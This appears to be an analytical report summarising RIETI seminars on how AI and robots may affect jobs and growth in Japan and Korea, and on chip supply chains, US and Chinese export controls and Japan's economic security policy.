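Here m is the level of a skill that the job needs and s is the level AI or robots can reach. The function d is close to 1 when s is well above m and close to 0 when s is well below it. The result is roughly the share of a job that machines could do, with more demanding skills weighted more heavily. It rises from 0.52 in 2024 to 0.99 in 2040 for general clerks, and from 0.06 to 0.70 for researchers. Thirteen people are too few to support such exact numbers, and AI has advanced so quickly since 2024 that the early figures for researchers are probably too low.

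A job with a high score may still exist at that date. Fukao assumed that companies would adopt a technology eight years after it first paid for itself at a 500-person firm, because laws, suppliers and staff take time to adjust. At a firm of that size, the machines in use in 2040 would be those that were worth buying by 2032.

With these assumptions, Japan's private capital stock grows by 30% in real terms while the return on it hardly falls, partly because companies shift towards software and information equipment. Automation comes much later to elderly care than to medicine, although the main jobs in each face similar risk. Fukao assumed that larger employers gain more from AI and robots, and 51% of staff in medicine work at sites with at least 100 employees, compared with 15% in care.

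This assumption fits robots better than chatbots. Konishi found little difference by company size in who paid for stand-alone AI. *AI Use by Japanese Firms* (Motohashi and Kim, 2024) reports that adoption was not necessarily high among large companies in a survey of 650 firms. A care home can buy a chatbot subscription far more easily than a lifting robot, so small employers may adopt cheap software sooner than Fukao projects.

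Matsuo Takemasa, the METI official who commented on the talk, co-wrote the paper it was based on, Fukao, Matsuo and Yoshino's *AI and Robotics Technology and Changes in Production Structure* (2025). The session therefore had no outside commentator, but Fukao openly acknowledged the uncertainties. A few AI companies might keep prices high, or competition from cheaper Chinese models might lower them. Fukao also said that an "AI bubble" might collapse.

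### Lee's growth accounting for Korea

Jong-Wha Lee of Korea University asked on 6 March 2026 whether AI and better skills could make up for a shrinking workforce. Lee (2026), in *Demographic Change and Korea's Growth Prospects*, used growth accounting, which divides a country's growth among its sources. Economists multiply the growth of each input by its share of national income, and whatever remains is total factor productivity. Lee's slides give these figures for South Korea from 2010 to 2019:

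| Source of growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Amount of labour | 0.34 |
| Human capital (skills and education) | 0.47 |
| Physical capital | 1.79 |
| Total factor productivity | 0.74 |
| **GDP growth** | **3.33** |

The working-age population will shrink by about 1.4% a year from 2023 to 2050. Lee's figures imply that labour earns about 57% of national income, so this decline reduces growth by about 0.8 percentage points a year (1.4 × 0.57). If the other three sources of growth kept adding 3.0 points, the economy would grow by about 2.2% a year. The OECD expects growth of less than 1% by the 2040s, which would require those sources to weaken too.

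Lee cited an estimate by the IMF and the Bank of Korea that AI could raise Korean GDP by 12.6% in the medium to long run. Spread over ten years, that would add about 1.2 percentage points to growth each year, more than enough to offset the loss of workers. Over twenty years, it would add only 0.6 points a year, which would not be enough. Lee also cited Acemoglu's estimate of 0.1 points a year, which would hardly help, and Aghion and Bunel's range of 0.8 to 1.3. Whether AI can offset the loss of workers therefore depends on how quickly it is adopted and on which estimate is right, which remains uncertain.

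Lee thought growth of around 2% might remain possible with the right reforms, including better digital skills for older workers, schooling that stresses critical thinking and communication, and a labour market in which people can change jobs more easily. Lee also proposed a higher retirement age in the slides. Iwata Kazumasa, president of the Japan Center for Economic Research, thought abolishing mandatory retirement deserved serious consideration. Iwata also suggested that Japan adopt a national goal such as becoming one of the top five AI powers.

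### Jobs and training

The economists disagree most sharply about jobs. Baldwin thought generative AI would mostly assist people. Fukao's slides cite Baldwin's talk and the view that AI narrows the gap between skilled and unskilled workers, but Fukao also considered robots, and gave warehouse picking at Amazon as an example of job losses. In Lee's figures, 24% of Korean jobs are highly exposed to AI in a way that should raise pay and productivity, and 27% in a way that puts jobs or income at risk.

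The evidence on inequality is just as mixed. Branstetter's team found no change in the earnings gap inside firms that invent AI, but its data do not cover the firms that buy AI from them, where most of the effect on pay may occur. Baldwin expected AI to raise lower earners' incomes most. Lee warned that older workers with few skills faced greater risks.

They agreed more about what governments should do. Lee wanted workers to be able to move to more productive jobs, and Fukao partly blamed low job mobility and weak retraining for Japan's slow adoption of information technology since the 1990s. Fukao also wanted automation tools that small businesses can use and better support from the companies selling them. Baldwin wanted schools to teach students to use AI from high school onward, and Konishi expected that people would soon have no choice but to use it. None of the five had tested a training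 scheme or a labour reform, so officials would need other evidence to choose between them.

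## Officials and analysts on AI, chips and economic security

The economists mostly asked how much Japan could gain from AI it can freely buy, while the speakers on economic security asked what would happen if a supplier refused to sell or could not deliver. A Japanese language model does not remove that risk, since NEC tested its model, cotomi, on processors from the American company NVIDIA.

### The 2023 series

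RIETI and METI opened their joint series, "New Horizons of Economic Security", on 19 September 2023 and held six sessions by 20 December. Hirai Hirohide, a former METI vice-minister for international affairs, was the commentator at each.

Suzuki Kazuto, a University of Tokyo professor who also directed the Institute of Geoeconomics, a private think tank, spoke first. Suzuki's slides, *地経学時代の経済安全保障* ("Economic security in the age of geoeconomics"), define the subject as building the capacity to resist pressure that other countries apply by economic means. Dependence creates the weakness, so a country gains an advantage by depending less on others while they depend more on it. Suzuki gave each half of this a name and a doubt:

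- **Strategic autonomy** means relying less on any one country for strategic goods. Suzuki asked how much a country should pay for it, and how far it should compromise on free trade.
- **Strategic indispensability** means supplying something that other countries cannot do without, which deters them from attacking. Suzuki asked whether politicians might then push such an industry around.

Japan's Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 does more for autonomy than for indispensability. It supports stockpiles, new suppliers and substitute materials, and it lets the government vet equipment for essential services such as electricity, telecommunications and finance. The act also supports advanced research and keeps some patents secret, but Suzuki thought these measures mainly reduced Japan's dependence on others. Being ahead in a technology does not make a country indispensable if others can manage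 without it. The argument was conceptual, and the slides contain no measurements.

Gill Pratt, Toyota's chief scientist, spoke on 20 December. He had managed robotics and brain-inspired computing programmes at DARPA, the US defence agency for advanced research, from 2010 to 2015. According to RIETI's *An Overview of Economic Security (5)* (2023), Pratt explained how Toyota could apply DARPA's lessons on developing technology. He and Hirai then discussed start-ups, the competition for researchers, DARPA's role in American industrial policy, and how economic security policy relates to innovation in companies. RIETI's written account lists these subjects but not either man's conclusions.

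A week earlier, on 13 December, Mukesh Khare, general manager of IBM Semiconductors, had given a talk outside the series, on supply chains and "securing the future of computing". IBM was then helping Rapidus, a new Japanese chipmaker, develop advanced chips, so it had a commercial interest in the subject. Nishikawa Kazumi, who ran METI's economic security office, moderated. RIETI posted videos of the talk and the questions but no written summary.

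### How a chip supply chain becomes a means of pressure

Training a large AI model takes thousands of advanced processors, and no country makes them alone. Joris Teer, an analyst at the European Union Institute for Security Studies, described the chain on 6 June 2024. RIETI (2024) summarised the talk in the autumn issue of its magazine, with these strengths at each stage:

| Stage | Who was strong in 2024 |
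|---|---|
| Chip design | United States |
| Manufacturing machines | Mostly Europe and the United States |
| Wafers and chemicals | Japan, among others |
| Forming circuits on the wafer | Companies from the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and Europe |
| Cutting and packaging the chips | China, with 29% to 40% |
| Rare earths | China, with about 68% of mining and 90% of refining |
| Germanium | China, with about 97% of ore |

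A country that controls one stage of chip production can put pressure on other countries if they have no quick substitute. The United States did this on 7 October 2022 with new export controls. Mireya Solís of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, explained on 4 July 2024 that the controls limited China's access to powerful chips for training AI, the machines that make them, and American expertise. The rules also applied to companies outside the United States, so a Chinese AI developer could not avoid them simply by ordering the same chip from a factory in Taiwan. The United States still needed help from the Netherlands and Japan, which had begun to cooperate.

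China can also apply pressure through its supply of raw materials. In the same issue of the magazine, Nishikawa said that China was tightening its export controls on gallium, germanium and graphite. A chip factory that cannot get a material it needs may have to stop production, even if it has good machines.

Solís described the American rules as they stood in 2024, and Washington has since tightened some controls and relaxed others. In December 2025 President Trump said that NVIDIA could sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China. A government can therefore use the same supply chain to bargain in trade talks as well as to block sales.

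Supplies can also fail without an export ban. Teer said that a one-day power cut in Texas had stopped chip production lines for a month. In Teer's judgment, China could hold a two-week military exercise that kept fuel ships away from Taiwan, and the resulting chip shortage might last far longer than the exercise.

### Measuring dependence

On 20 June 2024, Kim Byung-Yeon of Seoul National University presented an index of trade dependence. It uses United Nations trade data to score each country's power to hurt others by withholding exports, and its vulnerability if imports stop. China's score for export power grew eightfold between 2001 and 2021, to about eight times the American score. Japan and South Korea were among the five most vulnerable countries in every category of critical goods.

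The index shows where trade is concentrated, but it is weaker evidence of how much harm a cut-off would do. RIETI's chairman, Fukao, explained why in a discussion with Nishikawa. Governments often control a few very specific products, and even the most detailed customs codes group these with many others. Estimates of the damage also depend heavily on how easily buyers can find a substitute, which varies by product.

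Terada Takashi of Doshisha University told a seminar on 22 December 2023 that China had restricted Australian goods after Australia called for an independent inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. According to RIETI (2024), Australia lost nearly 6 billion Australian dollars in sales but recovered about 5 billion within a year. Terada credited the recovery to companies' efforts and government support. Exporters can sell wine and lobsters to other buyers, but a company that loses its supply of advanced AI chips has far fewer alternatives.

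### What METI wants

Nishikawa gave the fullest statement of the ministry's position in that discussion with Fukao. METI wants free trade and markets to remain the rule, and the state to intervene only where a technology or supply chain is especially important. American officials call this "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a short list of technologies. Nishikawa named computing, clean energy and biotechnology as the emerging technologies to watch. The ministry also wants to combine protection with support for industry, and to work with like-minded countries because no company or country can manage a whole supply chain alone.

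Nishikawa admitted that nobody had yet worked out how far a government should intervene in business for the sake of security, and he asked academics to help. This is a large gap in the policy, because each new control can seem reasonable by itself while the overall scope of the controls keeps growing.

METI also depends on companies for information about their suppliers. The Institute of Geoeconomics warns in *Identifying choke points in the semiconductor supply chain* that companies may withhold this information if they are unsure whether sharing it could hurt them.

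METI's support for chipmaking is its most ambitious attempt to help an industry for security reasons. On 18 January 2024 Kanazashi Hisashi, director of its IT Industry Division, said that Rapidus aimed to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips in 2027. *Japan's Economic Security and the Semiconductor Industry*, from APARC, a research centre at Stanford University, puts Japan's technology for logic chips at 40 nanometres. Smaller numbers mean newer generations, so Rapidus is trying to skip several at once.

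Finding staff may be as hard as finding the technology. At the same session Houkin Kiyohiro, president of Hokkaido University, said that Japan trained about 2,000 advanced specialists a year, half as many as employers needed. A new government programme would add about 2,500, but Houkin did not expect its full effect for five or six years, by which time Rapidus plans to have started mass production.

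RIETI's policy evaluation centre estimated the effects of the chip subsidies before the results were known. It used three economic models and put a value on keeping chips available if foreign supplies stopped, which gives officials more than a general appeal to security. But the subsidised companies supplied the production plans behind the estimates, so overly optimistic plans would make the subsidies look better than they are.

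### Motohashi on innovation in three countries

Motohashi Kazuyuki, a University of Tokyo professor and RIETI fellow, asked on 2 July 2025 how Japan should respond to the technology conflict between the United States and China. Motohashi's slides, *米中ハイテク摩擦化での日本の対応* ("Japan's response to US-China high-tech friction"), describe a way to trace ideas from scientific papers to patents and then to products. Researchers can link papers to patents by matching authors with inventors, and patents to products through the companies that filed the patents.

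The comparison of the three countries covers the second link, from patents to products. It uses 11,063 companies with patents: 4,689 American, 4,108 Chinese and 2,266 Japanese. The method has four steps:

1. A machine-learning model reads company websites and learns which pages and words best show that a company holds patents. These words describe its products.
2. The researchers turn each group's patents into a list of numbers, T, and its product words into another, P.
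3. For each country and type of company, they estimate a table of weights, A, that converts technology into products: P = A × T.
4. They apply one country's weights to another country's technology and compare the predicted products with the real ones.

For Japan and the United States, the measure is:

difference = angle between P(Japan) and A(US) × T(Japan)

An angle of zero would mean that American companies would turn Japanese technology into the same products as Japanese companies do. Among established companies, the average angle was 43.6 degrees between Japan and the United States, 49.5 between Japan and China, and 49.9 between the United States and China. Japanese companies are therefore closer to American companies than to Chinese ones in how they turn patents into products.

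Translation errors could distort this result. When the researchers tested how well their method matched words with English, the first match was right for only 18% of Japanese words and 22% of Chinese words. But since Chinese words matched slightly better, poor translation probably does not explain why China looks more distant than Japan from the United States.

Motohashi also compared new and established companies within each country. The difference was largest in the United States (28.2 degrees), followed by Japan (26.1) and China (25.0). Motohashi took this as a sign that start-ups matter more to early innovation in America. This ranking is much less reliable, because the Japanese figure is based on only 98 start-ups, and results vary so much between industries in Japan and China that gaps of one to three degrees may mean little.

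Motohashi's advice covers basic science, start-ups that use it, and innovation in large companies:

| | Basic science | Science-based start-ups | Large companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **At home** | Public funding and competition between universities | More venture capital and training for founders | Tax relief for research and better supply chains |
| **With China** | More exchange | Bring in Chinese technology | Cooperate where China is strong, such as the internet and telecommunications |
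| **With the United States** | More exchange | Join American networks of start-ups and investors | Find projects that benefit both sides |

To reconcile this openness with security, Motohashi wanted the government to state clearly which fields it would protect. Researchers and companies could then work freely in all other fields, with closer ties to both Silicon Valley and Shenzhen.

The advice rests mostly on judgment, because the angles show how companies use their patents but do not measure the risk that a joint project will leak technology or help a foreign army. The slides also do not list the fields to be protected, and choosing them is the hardest part of the proposal. Motohashi saw room to cooperate with China in telecommunications, but that is one of the services whose equipment the government can vet under Japan's security law.

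### Miller and Goujon on the contest over AI

Two sessions in 2026 dealt most directly with competition between states over AI. Chris Miller, a Tufts University historian who wrote *Chip War*, spoke on 2 April about the geopolitics of AI supply chains. RIETI announced that he would draw lessons from the history of the chip industry about weak points in supply, changing industrial policy and the strategic importance of AI.

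More material is available from Miller's earlier visit, on 27 January 2023. In *Chip War*, his slides for that talk, Miller (2023) traced the chip industry to the Cold War, when its first large orders were for NASA rockets and nuclear missiles. On this account, military demand shaped the industry from the start, so today's security controls are less of a break with its past than they may seem. RIETI stated in its announcement of the talk, *"Chip War" and Its Implications for Japanese Industrial and Security Policies*, that Taiwan made 90% of the world's most advanced processors. That figure is now dated, since the Taiwanese company TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona.

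On 13 November 2026, Reva Goujon of Rhodium Group spoke on "US-China technology competition and Tokyo's role in the trusted tech coalition". RIETI lists the title and participants but no summary, so there is no written record of what Goujon thinks Tokyo should do.

Nambu Tomoshige, who by then held Kanazashi's former post at METI, commented on and moderated both sessions. The ministry chose Nambu, the official responsible for the chip and computer industries, rather than a trade negotiator, to question both speakers. RIETI has published no text of Nambu's remarks, so the ministry's recorded views on chips remain those of Nishikawa and Kanazashi from 2024.

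### Controls or openness

Matthew Goodman of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, presented the American case for chip controls in the joint series on 17 November 2023. According to RIETI's *An Overview of Economic Security (3)* (2023), the US government feared that China would use advanced chips in military AI, so it saw the issue primarily as one of national security. Japan worried more about competitiveness, cyberattacks and keeping businesses running. Goodman expected the controls to keep tightening unless China changed course. The H200 decision has since made that forecast partly out of date.

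Teer used Europe's dependence on Russian gas to argue for acting early. Russia's share of Europe's natural gas rose from about 20% in 2011–2012 to 45% just before the invasion of Ukraine, because leaders did not think it worth paying more for safer supplies. The price rise after the invasion reportedly cost Europe about a trillion dollars. Teer wanted Europe, Japan, the United States and South Korea to warn China that an attack on Taiwan or a blockade would bring massive sanctions. The gas figures are good evidence for finding other suppliers before a crisis, but they do not show that a threat of sanctions would deter China.

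Goodman was cautious about sanctions too. Many studies had found that sanctions generally failed, and the sanctions on Russia had not changed its behaviour, though they might weaken its army over time. Chip controls have the narrower aim of slowing China's progress, so they could succeed without changing any Chinese policy. None of the speakers quantified how much the controls had slowed that progress.

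One argument for openness is that controls can do harm. Solís warned that adding too many technologies to the list could harm open research and companies with close ties to China. Kawase Tsuyoshi, a trade lawyer at Sophia University and a RIETI fellow, argued at a RIETI symposium in April 2024 that open trade makes supplies safer because a country under pressure can find other partners, and cited Australia as an example. In *U.S. Semiconductor Export Restrictions on China*, Kawase (2025) later examined whether world trade rules permit broad, long-term controls for security or only strict, narrow ones.

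Working with trusted partners is a middle course, but they compete with one another. Goodman said this competition made it easier for Japan and the United States to agree on what to withhold from China than to develop technology together. James Schoff of Sasakawa Peace Foundation USA, an American policy group, thought AI rules might also divide the two countries. In RIETI's *Recent US Trends in Economic Security* (2024), he expected the US government to go beyond what American and Japanese standards bodies were discussing, with certificates for cloud services and rules against tampering with AI models during development. A Japanese AI company could then follow Japan's guidance and still fail American requirements.

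Companies have to make decisions before governments settle these questions. On 13 March 2026 Tagami Eiki of the Institute of Geoeconomics, who had handled economic security at a trading company, told them to judge each decision by its security risk as well as its profit. Tagami noted in the slides that two managers looking at the same sales figures will usually agree, but may reach opposite views of a security risk because they know different things. Tagami therefore wanted a specialist team to gather information and set out tasks for each department. Lawyers, for example, should shorten contracts and revise the clauses on events beyond a company's control before a crisis begins.
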